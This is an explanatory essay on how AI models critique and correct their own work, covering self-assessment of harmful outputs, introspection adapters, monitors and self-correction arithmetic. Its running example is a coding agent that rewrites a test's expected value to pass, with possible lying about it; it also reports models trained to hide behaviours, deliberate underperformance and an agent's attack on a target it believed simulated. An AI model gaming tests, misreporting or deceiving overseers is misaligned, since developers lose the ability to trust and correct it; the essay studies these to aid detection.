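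These three models also tended to deny that they would give the harmful answers they had written. When Weckauff and colleagues showed the insecure-code model one of its own harmful answers beside a harmless alternative and asked which it would be more likely to give, it picked its own only 14% of the time. It picked its own harmless answers 97% of the time. This doesn't contradict Betley and colleagues' finding, because a model can identify its code as insecure without identifying itself as harmful in general.

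None of the three is a fanatic, since a fanatic would recognise the harmful answers as its own and defend them. The models that chose the harmful description are better candidates. One description was of an assistant that considers gender equality unnecessary, and a model could choose it because it agrees with that view. Consistent with this, the models trained on medical and sports advice rated themselves as less misaligned than the model trained on financial advice, although their answers were about as harmful. But nobody asked the models to defend those answers, and a model can also call itself harmful because it is playing a villain.

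A probe distinguished harmful from harmless answers in all six models, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.95. It did not reliably predict how the models rated themselves, and the activation patterns for harm and for self-rating were nearly independent. A developer could therefore look for harm directly rather than for conflict. However, Weckauff and colleagues averaged the activations over the whole answer, so the probe may have picked up on harmful content that a reader could also see in the text.

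### Asking for a description instead of a verdict

When a model treats its harmful behaviour as right, its judgement of that behaviour is useless to someone with different values, but its description might still be useful. In *Introspection Adapters* (2026), Shenoy, Yang and colleagues developed a way to get such descriptions. They gave hundreds of copies of a model known behaviours, such as playing down fire risks, and trained one small set of extra weights, called an adapter, that made each copy describe its own behaviour. They could then attach the adapter to a new version of the model and ask that version what it had learned.

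An automated investigator had ten guesses at what each of 56 models was hiding. All the models had been trained not to confess their hidden behaviours. The investigator succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter, compared with 53% with the next-best tool. Much smaller adapters also worked to some extent, which suggests that the models already contained the information and needed only a small change to report it.

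The reports revealed less about why a model behaved as it did. One test model had learned 52 habits that exploit the biases of an automated grader. It reported 16 of them with the adapter and 2 without it, but it never reported that it was trying to please the grader. A reader would have to infer that aim from the list of habits.

When a model has none of the behaviours that the adapter learned to report, the adapter often reports one anyway, so its reports are leads to investigate. Shenoy and colleagues also tried it on two models that deliberately underperform. It reported something like deliberate underperformance in 33% of its answers about them, and in 16% of its answers about models that don't deliberately underperform.

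Shenoy and colleagues chose the behaviours in advance, whereas developers often worry about unintended side effects. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, used 213 publicly available fine-tuned models, many of them made for purposes unrelated to safety. They measured how readily each model went along with harmful requests before and after its fine-tuning, then trained adapters to report whether it had become safer or riskier. The adapters also worked, to a degree, on models and types of harm absent from their training. The researchers' own tests defined "riskier", so the model did not have to think the change was bad to report it.

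### A critic with the same values

A critic can find fault with an act only if it has an accurate account of the act and a standard the act fails to meet. Suppose the coding agent in the online shop endorses its edit to the test. A copy of the agent that reviews the change in a fresh conversation would have the same facts and priorities, so it would probably approve. Adding more copies would probably not help, because they would share those facts and priorities too.

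A fresh copy would have been more useful against Mythos 5, whose misreading of its surroundings depended on the task it was doing. The copies that judged the evidence piece by piece mostly got it right, even though they had the same weights as the original. Fresh context can remove a bias that built up during a task, but not values the model brings to every task.

Using a different model as the critic helps only if it judges by different standards and isn't persuaded by the actor's reasons. Anthropic tested a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.8 on the PyPI incident. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about half when it couldn't. A model that treats harmful behaviour as right might make a critic miss harmful actions in the same way, since its justifications would be sincere and possibly well argued.

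A developer could ask the agent what it did without asking whether it was right. An honest agent that believes its edit was right should still admit that it changed the expected price in a test and didn't change the code that calculates the discount. The developer could then object. The question must be specific, because "What did you fix?" invites the agent to describe the edit favourably. The developer could also ask whether the edit complied with a given standard, such as a written rule against editing tests. The agent can answer that accurately even if it thinks the rule is foolish.

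A fanatic might also lie about the edit if it expected the developer to undo it. It would approve of both the edit and the lie, but it would still have to represent what it did to deny it. A deception probe might catch that denial, even though a probe for conflict over the edit would find nothing.

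## When a critique improves the result

A developer who asks a model to review its work usually wants the work improved as well as judged. In 2023, Aman Madaan and colleagues tested a simple method for doing this, called Self-Refine. The same model writes a draft, criticises it, and revises it using the criticism, and the cycle can repeat. The model needs no further training.

The survey *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (2023) describes critique and revision as two separate functions:

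critic: (question, draft) → feedback

reviser: (question, draft, feedback) → new answer

The feedback can range from the single word "wrong" to a page of comments. Critique and revision can each fail while the other works, so a good critique doesn't guarantee a good revision.

Self-Refine worked best on style. *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) reproduces some of the original results, in which GPT-4's revised dialogue replies beat its first drafts by 74.6% to 25.4%. Gains on reasoning tasks were smaller. Revision can make most replies a little more engaging, but it can't improve a sum that is already correct and may make it wrong.

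### Gains and losses

For answers that are either right or wrong, the effect of one round of critique and revision is:

change in accuracy = (share wrong × chance flagged × chance fixed) − (share right × chance flagged and spoiled)

Suppose a critique flags half of the wrong answers and the revision fixes 40% of those, so that 20% of all wrong answers become right. The critique also flags 8% of the right answers, and half of those become wrong, so the revision spoils 4% of all right answers. For 1,000 questions, the results depend heavily on where the model starts:

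| | Starts 75% correct | Starts 95% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 250 | 50 |
| Wrong answers flagged | 125 | 25 |
| Wrong answers fixed | 50 | 10 |
| Right answers | 750 | 950 |
| Right answers flagged | 60 | 76 |
| Right answers spoiled | 30 | 38 |
| Accuracy after revision | 77.0% | 92.2% |

Both models criticise and revise equally well. The second one loses because it has few errors to fix and many right answers to spoil.

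Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, and Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, give the same condition for a gain:

share of wrong answers fixed / share of right answers spoiled > accuracy / (1 − accuracy)

The right-hand side is 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%. The example's ratio of 5 is therefore high enough at 75% accuracy but not at 95%. A model that starts at 95% will lose accuracy if it spoils more than one in 19 of its right answers, even if it fixes every error.

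More rounds don't solve the problem. According to *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025), if the two rates stay the same from round to round, accuracy approaches a fixed level:

final accuracy = fix rate / (fix rate + spoil rate)

The paper derives this for a single question, but applying it to the averages above gives 0.20/0.24, or about 83%. The weaker model's accuracy would rise towards 83%, and the stronger model's would fall towards it. In practice the rates probably change, since the easiest errors are corrected first.

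The same arithmetic explains results that would otherwise look contradictory. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, asked 29 open models to revise their answers without any new information. Two of them fixed the same share of their errors, with opposite results:

| | Llama 3.1 70B, yes-or-no reading questions | Llama 3.1 8B, school mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Initial accuracy | 89% | 17% |
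| Wrong answers fixed | 122 of 349 (35%) | 381 of 1,089 (35%) |
| Right answers spoiled | 159 of 2,921 (5%) | 44 of 230 (19%) |
| Change in accuracy | −1.1 points | +25.5 points |

The smaller model changed a much larger share of its right answers to wrong ones, but it had few right answers to begin with. Its initial accuracy of 17% is also suspiciously low. In Tsui's experiment, the same model solved 65% of a set of school mathematics problems, even with an error in the user's message. Some of the 25-point gain may come from a second attempt at the problem rather than from criticism of the first.

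The weakest term is often the chance that a flagged answer gets fixed. *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) found that when models reviewed their own answers to mathematics and science questions, between 65% and 89% of the answers they changed ended up wrong, depending on the model and the questions. Nearly all of these had also been wrong before the change, so the model had reason to abandon its answer but did not replace it with a correct one.

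### Asking again with nothing new

In 2024, Jie Huang and colleagues published an influential demonstration that self-correction can make answers worse. GPT-4 correctly answered 191 of 200 school mathematics problems, but only 183 after one round of self-correction. Reitich points out that there was little room for improvement, since only nine answers were wrong to begin with. The model must have changed between 8 and 17 correct answers to wrong ones, depending on how many of the nine it fixed.

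Huang and colleagues also tried having the model revise only its wrong answers, which they identified using the true answers. The score then rose to 195. The model fixed only four of its nine errors, but it couldn't make any right answers wrong because it didn't revise them. Some earlier successes had relied on this kind of help, which requires already knowing the answers.

The 2024 survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* also found no earlier work showing that a model could generally correct itself using only feedback from a prompted language model. The exceptions were tasks unusually suited to self-correction, such as those whose answers break down into parts the model can check one at a time.

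Newer models do better, at least on some tasks. Stav and colleagues tested five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found that self-correction raised the pooled results on every benchmark. The gains were largest on a logic puzzle in which the model must set variables to true or false so that every condition in a set holds. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one only requires going through the conditions. Self-correction removed about 66% of the errors on average and turned at most 2.1% of all answers from right to wrong.

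The check worked without new outside information because the puzzle itself contains the standard an answer has to meet. Stav and colleagues had two other models rate how easily answers could be checked on each of a varied set of reasoning tasks. Tasks rated easier to check showed larger gains (a correlation of 0.65).

On hard multiple-choice exam questions, by contrast, revision corrected only about as many answers as it spoiled. Gemini 2.5 Pro fixed 16% of its wrong answers and changed 27% of its right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy still rose from 34% to 35% because it had started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones.

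The newest results are also mixed. *SIRIS* (2026) tests whether models can tell when an error in a simulator should change a recommendation based on that simulator. When GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed its choices, it corrected 31 and introduced 10 new errors, a net gain of 21. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15, a net gain of 2.

A developer can change these rates by rewording the request. Zhang tested five instructions on 11 models answering yes-or-no reading questions. On average, all five lowered accuracy, because the models changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. A neutral request did less damage than more forceful requests to switch answers. Changing a wrong yes-or-no answer always corrects it, so the models' only problem was choosing which answers to change.

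Another option is to revise only some answers. Zhang trained small classifiers to decide from the first answer whether to revise it. For Qwen2.5 7B on the reading questions, revising everything cut accuracy from 81% to 72%, while revising selectively raised it to 86%. But on a test of causal reasoning, another classifier kept the first answers and missed a 28-point gain from revision. Zhang treats these results as exploratory, partly because the test questions may not all have been independent of the classifiers' tuning.

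A fair test should also compare the revised answer with what the model could have produced with the same effort on its first attempt. Tie and colleagues (2025) benchmarked self-correction methods in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* and found that asking the model to reason step by step was competitive with them in accuracy and efficiency.

### Do stronger models correct less?

The break-even condition explains why revision can make a strong model less accurate even if it corrects the same share of its errors as a weak one. Li suggests that a strong model corrects a smaller share. On 500 school mathematics problems, DeepSeek-Chat was right 94% of the time and corrected 5 of its 30 errors (17%). GPT-3.5 was right 66% of the time and corrected 45 of 168 (27%), and Claude 3 Haiku was right 70% of the time and corrected 43 of 148 (29%).

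Li's explanation is that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors. A weak model may understand a problem and slip in the arithmetic, which a second look can catch. A strong model rarely slips, so its remaining errors more often come from misreading the problem, and it may misread it the same way again. GPT-3.5 classified 62% of its own errors as calculation mistakes, while DeepSeek-Chat put only 22% of its errors in that category. (The models may have classified their errors wrongly, of course.)

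The evidence for the finding is thin. DeepSeek-Chat made only 30 errors, so its true correction rate could plausibly lie between 6% and 35%, a range that includes the other two models' rates. The models also revised different problems. The 30 that DeepSeek-Chat got wrong were probably among the hardest, and GPT-3.5 might have corrected even fewer of those.

Stav and colleagues published counts that allow a rough check of Li's pattern on newer models. On open-ended reasoning questions, Gemini 3 Pro was by far the most accurate but corrected only 9% of its errors, compared with 14% to 24% for the other four models. On the logic puzzle, it corrected all of its few errors, while the others corrected between 50% and 74%. So Li's pattern doesn't hold on every task. It may hold mainly where a model has no easy way to check an answer, because the errors a strong model still makes there are the ones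 it can't recognise.

### Telling the model where the error is

In 2024, Gladys Tyen and colleagues tested models' ability to find mistakes separately from their ability to fix them. The models were poor at finding errors in a chain of reasoning but could often correct an error when told where it was.

That is encouraging, but a true location reveals more than a place to look. It also reveals that the answer is wrong, so the model no longer has to decide which answers to revise. In the worked example, this would raise the chance of flagging a wrong answer from 50% to 100% and reduce the losses to zero. Even if the revision still fixed only 40% of the flagged answers, the first model would rise from 75% to 85% and the second from 95% to 97%. (A single "Wait" gives a weaker hint of the same kind.)

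A model's own guess about the location is much less useful. When Li asked three models to locate their errors and gave them their guesses as hints, the share of errors that GPT-3.5 corrected fell from 27% to 15%, and Claude 3 Haiku's fell from 29% to 13%. DeepSeek-Chat improved from 5 corrected errors to 8 in the paper's figures, although Li writes that the hints hurt all three models. A wrong hint can do harm by drawing the model's attention to a sound step and away from the faulty one.

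### Tests, tools and exact feedback

CRITIC, which Zhibin Gou and colleagues introduced in 2023, lets a model consult outside tools before it writes its critique. For example, a search result can contradict a false date, and running a program can show that it crashes. This evidence comes from outside the model, so it doesn't depend on any internal conflict.

Even a good critique helps only if the model uses it. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models with close to ideal feedback. Whenever a model answered wrongly, the error was explained by GPT-4.1 mini, which had the correct answer and, for some tasks, a full solution. The researchers hid the final answer from the model under test, which could then try again, up to ten times. Only wrong answers went back for revision, so accuracy could not fall.

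All the models improved, mostly in the first two to four rounds, and then levelled off. The researchers estimated how accurate each model would have become if it had fully used the good feedback. Even the best models ended 15 to 25 points below that estimate on a set of competition mathematics problems, and 3 to 8 points below it on graduate-level science questions.

The feedback was not always good, so the researchers had another model classify the errors that Claude 3.7 never fixed. Between 63% and 100% of these errors persisted despite clear and accurate feedback, depending on the subject and on whether Claude reasoned at length first. Human annotators agreed with 96% of the classifications they checked.

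On multiple-choice questions, models often returned to an option they had just been told was wrong. When the only feedback was that its answer was wrong, Llama 4 Maverick reached about 86% on the science questions after ten rounds. Each question has four options, so ruling out the rejected ones would have given 100% by the fourth attempt.

The models' confidence in their first answers did not predict whether they would improve, which counts against overconfidence as the cause. The researchers also ruled out familiarity with the subject and the number of reasoning steps, and they have no settled explanation. As in the replays of Mythos 5's attack, having the contradicting information was not enough to make a model act on it.

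*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used tasks that a program can check perfectly, so the quality of the feedback was not in doubt. One task required a text with an exact number of words that kept certain phrases. If a draft had 112 words and the target was 100, the program returned both numbers and an instruction to cut 12. Other tasks required particular words in particular places or limited the length of each sentence. Each of the 19 models could revise up to eight times, and the program listed every remaining fault each time.

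Average success ranged from 17.4% to 99.8%:

| Model | Success within eight revisions |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.8% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 69.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 56.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 17.4% |

The best current models have nearly solved these tasks, but a model's size and age don't fully predict how well it uses feedback. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, did better than several much larger ones. Better drafts don't fully explain this. When the researchers gave Llama and Qwen3 14B the same drafts for the word-count task, all written by Qwen3 14B, Llama succeeded on 84.6% of them and Qwen3 14B on 15.8%.

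When the program prompted Qwen3 30B-A3B to make changes ranging from cutting ten words to adding twenty, the median change in length was zero. In unsuccessful runs, models often resubmitted an earlier text, and a model that had started repeating itself was much less likely to succeed later.

The near-perfect scores at the top are consistent with *Feedback Friction*. An instruction to cut 12 words specifies the fix, whereas a model told that it misapplied a theorem still has to solve the problem. More realistic tasks fall in between. *CCTU* (2026) gave models detailed feedback on errors they made while using software tools under several constraints at once. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65% of its errors, the highest share of any model, and OpenAI's o3 corrected 19%.

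Outside feedback can also be wrong, and relying on it then makes results worse again. Developers often have a model write tests for its own code, but a faulty test can reject correct code. *ExeCRE* (2026) describes a programming problem where a model's first solution was correct and passed all the official tests, but a generated test rejected it because the code that produced the test was unreliable. The paper's method discards tests from unreliable sources, which greatly reduced false alarms.

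Help from another model carries the same risk. Reitich had two models solve 500 arithmetic problems, then gave each the other's worked solutions. Llama 3.2's solutions helped Mistral fix 263 errors and made only 10 of its right answers wrong. Mistral's solutions helped Llama 3.2 fix 32 errors but made 114 of its right answers wrong. A second model used as a checker therefore has to be reliable on the questions the first model gets wrong, and must not cause it to change right answers to wrong ones.

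### Giving the model a written principle

A model can learn from a test that its code fails, but a program can't easily check whether an answer is fair or a repair is honest. In those cases, a developer can write a principle and ask the model to judge its draft by it.

Anthropic used this approach to train models in Constitutional AI, which it introduced in 2022. Researchers gave a model a harmful request and let it draft an answer. They then asked it to explain how the draft fell short of a principle from a written list, and to rewrite the draft to fix the problem. They could repeat these steps with other principles. They trained the model on the rewritten answers so it would learn to give such answers directly. In a second stage, a model compared pairs of answers using the principles, and its choices supplied the reward for further training.

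A principle can expose a failure that nothing had flagged, because the model can check its draft against the principle. If the online shop's developer forbids changes to the expected values in tests, the agent's edit breaks that rule, even if nothing in the agent marked the edit as wrong. As in the flanker experiment, the rule can exclude an answer without supplying a better one.

Studies of social bias show that adding one sentence to a prompt can change a model's answer. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Is Moral Self-correction An Innate Capability of Large Language Models?*, give the example of a question that asks whether a roommate or a person with a mental illness has trouble keeping a job. The question doesn't give enough information to tell, but a model may pick the person with the illness. Adding a request for an unbiased answer that doesn't rely on stereotypes can change the choice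 to "cannot answer".

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, measured this in Mistral 7B. After five rounds with such an instruction, the share of unbiased answers rose in all 11 bias categories they tested. On questions about age, it rose from 59% to 87%. Specific feedback from another model raised it to 99%.

These figures probably overstate how well the method works. The researchers used only questions whose correct answer is that nobody can tell, so a model that responded to the instruction by always declining to answer would have scored 100%, even though it would fail every question whose answer is in the text.

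The improvement doesn't show that the model understood what was wrong with its first answer, either. In a related test, an instruction or feedback led the model to write less toxic text. The researchers then showed it two of its own responses from the same series and asked which was less toxic. It chose correctly less often than it had made its text less toxic. On four of six kinds of bias, self-correction also made the model worse at identifying which group a question stereotyped. A principle can thus improve a model's output even when the model judges that output poorly, which is a problem if someone relies on its judgment. All the models in this study had seven or eight billion parameters, and larger ones may judge better.

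A principle helps only if the model can apply it. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) asked six models to match three handwritten exam answers about happiness to their writers. A 17-year-old wrote the most formal answer, but several models confidently attributed it to an adult. Lee then added one sentence reminding the models that people may adapt their style to their audience, as a student does when writing for a teacher. This raised one model's accuracy by 21 points and brought another's to the maximum, but it had no detectable effect on the three weakest models.

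Hindsight didn't help much either. After Lee revealed the true ages, one model blamed its own stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations. When it didn't know the answer, the same model had the lowest accuracy and the highest confidence of all the models. It could state a principle without applying it, but the experiment used only three texts, so the size of these effects may not carry over to other tasks.

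Some developers now train models to consult written rules. In 2024 OpenAI described deliberative alignment, which trains a model to recall the relevant parts of a safety specification and reason about them before it answers, rather than in a later critique. But the same model reads the rule, interprets the situation and decides whether the rule applies, so a mistake at any step can make a violation look like compliance.

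The cybersecurity incidents of 2026 show how much a rule's wording matters. A rule against harming real people might have done little to stop Claude Mythos 5, which treated its target as simulated, but a ban on the attack itself usually worked. A rule that forbids a specific act leaves less to interpret than one that forbids a harm, but it covers fewer cases. For example, a developer's ban on changing a test's expected values doesn't cover deleting the test.

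### Training a model to check itself

A developer can also train the model to make better use of what it has, instead of supplying something new each time. One early method was SCoRe, published in 2024 by Aviral Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever receives a reward. The model answers each problem twice. It receives extra reward for turning a wrong answer into a right one and loses reward for the reverse, so SCoRe trains both rates in the arithmetic at once. Without that adjustment, the model can score well by giving its best answer first and repeating it, without learning to correct its mistakes.

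Reasoning models learn to check themselves less directly. Developers reward them for correct final answers to problems in mathematics and code, and habits such as going back over a step emerge because they help. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, tested how well such habits work. They let a model write the opening of a solution, had another model insert an error, such as changing 1.5 to 15, and then let the first model continue. In a second version, the opening came from a different model. These are the shares of school mathematics problems that four of the seven models solved:

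| Model | No inserted error | Error in the model's own opening | Error in another model's opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 96% | 89% | 87% |
| QwQ 32B Preview (reasoning) | 95% | 66% | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% | 43% | 46% |
| Command R7B | 88% | 11% | 9% |

R1 recovered from nearly all the errors. It is also by far the largest of these models, so training may not be the only reason, but QwQ recovered more often than Llama 3.3 in its own text despite being half the size. QwQ's sharp drop in the last column suggests that its checking depended on its usual style of writing. Even the models without such training sometimes corrected themselves, which fits Tsui's view that training brings out an ability the models already have. The inserted errors were fairly crude, however, and a model's own mistakes may be harder to spot.

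Rewarding only the final answer does not directly train a model to critique its work accurately. In late 2025, DeepSeek's *DeepSeekMath-V2* also rewarded a model for accurately judging its own mathematical proofs. The developers first trained a separate model to grade proofs, then used its grades to reward good proofs and to check the proof-writing model's assessments of them. A model trained this way earns more reward for reporting a gap in its proof than for claiming the proof is complete, as long as the grader can find the gap.

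Training has not made an extra round of review reliably worthwhile. In Zhang's tests, Phi-4-reasoning-plus first answered 92% of school mathematics questions correctly, and a second pass fixed 27 answers but spoiled 31. The limit on its reasoning cut many attempts short, which may have affected the result. A model that already checks its work while writing has less to gain from a separate critique, and the break-even condition becomes harder to meet as its accuracy rises. In *CCTU*, reasoning at length before responding to feedback helped some models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, but made others worse. The paper suggests that the models that got worse used the extra time to defend a bad approach.

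### What would help the shop's agent

None of these experiments counted the four kinds of failure separately, so what they imply about each kind is partly guesswork. The edit in the online shop shows what each addition would have to do.

An agent that registered the failure doesn't need help finding it, so a plain request for a review may be enough if the agent is candid. Training that rewards accurate self-assessment could make it more candid. If it isn't candid, the developer should run the original test on the agent's code. The test will fail whatever the agent says, and an agent that wants the job to end will then have to fix the discount.

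When an agent has the judgement to catch a failure but doesn't apply it, almost anything that makes it look again should help. A review in a fresh conversation or a written rule about tests could be enough, and pointing the agent to the changed line would work even better. Training in self-checking also seems more promising for this failure than for others, because the agent only has to learn when to use an ability it already has.

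An agent that trusted the abandoned planning note needs the current pricing rule. Even seeing the original test fail might not correct the agent, because it expects an outdated test to fail. A ban on changing expected values could also prevent the edit, but the agent would still treat the wrong rule as current and might apply it elsewhere, for example by changing the shop's documentation to match.

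Endorsed failure is the hardest to correct with a critique, because the agent can overrule a general principle about honest repairs. A precise prohibition is more likely to work, because an agent may obey an instruction it disagrees with. Exact feedback that keeps the task open until the original test passes is also more likely to work, provided the agent can't edit that test. Either could produce a proper repair without changing the agent's opinion of the shortcut. Training might change that opinion, but only if the source of the reward can distinguish a repair from a rewritten test.
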